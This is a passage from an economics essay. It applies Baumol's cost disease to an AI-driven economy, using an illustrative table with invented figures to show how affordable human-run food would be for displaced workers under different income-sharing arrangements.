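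Baumol pointed out that society can afford these rising costs. A concert takes no more hours of work than it used to, and chairs take fewer, so people can have as many concerts as before and more chairs. Suppose a tenth of a country's workers produce its food in the old way while everyone else becomes ten times as productive. Food becomes ten times as expensive compared with other things, but it still takes only a tenth of the country's work, and people have ten times as much of everything else.

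This works only if the people buying the food share in the growth. When factory workers became more productive, their wages rose, so most families could pay the higher price of a concert. AI-run production could raise a country's income without raising most people's wages. Those people would then need to receive part of that income another way, such as through shares, government payments or public ownership.

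In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), wages grow faster than the economy for people who build AI, and in line with the economy for workers such as nurses, who neither build AI nor are replaced by it. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and customer service staff, earn less than before, even though total output is higher.

If a law kept AI out of food production, food workers would be in much the same position as the nurses. If the economy tripled in size and food workers' wages tripled with it, a family that used to earn $50,000 and spend $5,000 on food would have to pay $15,000 for the same human-run food, while AI-run food would cost $1,500 (g = 10). The table shows the effect on a family whose work AI can replace and whose wages have halved. All the figures are invented.

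| | Before AI | Wages only | Payments restore old income | Full share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family income | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Human-run food | $5,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Food as a share of income | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Left for everything else | $45,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $135,000 |
| Extra cost over AI-run food, as a share of income | | 54% | 27% | 9% |

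The farms, their workers and their prices are the same in the last three columns. With a full share of the growth, the family gives up 9% of its income to keep its food human-run and is still three times as rich as before. With wages alone, it gives up more than half and would have strong reason to vote against the law or buy AI-run food illegally.

Jackson and Kanik calculate the taxes that could pay for two levels of support. One keeps workers whom AI replaces at their old level of consumption. The tax rate needed for this rises at first, then falls as taxpayers get richer. The other gives every worker an equal share of the gains, and needs a tax rate that keeps rising as AI improves. Their model has only one consumer good, so it leaves out the rising price of human-run food. This matters because a family restored to its old income would be worse off than before if it had to buy human-run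 food, which would take 30% of its income instead of 10% (third column of money in the table).

The example probably exaggerates the burden on workers who lose out. Some of them would compete for jobs in human-run food production, which would hold down wages and prices there. If everyone's wages fell together, the labour in human-run food would still cost about a tenth of what people earned. The land and energy used to produce the food would be harder to afford, because farms would have to match what AI-run firms would pay for them.

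In the long run Restrepo describes, wages stop rising while the income from computing power keeps growing. Human-run food would then become easier to afford every year for anyone who received a share of that income. If workers earned 100 in total, 10 of it for producing food, the food would cost 10% of their wages. If they also received 900 from AI-run production, it would cost only 1% of their income. But people with so much other income might not want to farm for the old wage, and the food would become more expensive again if farms had to pay more to attract them.
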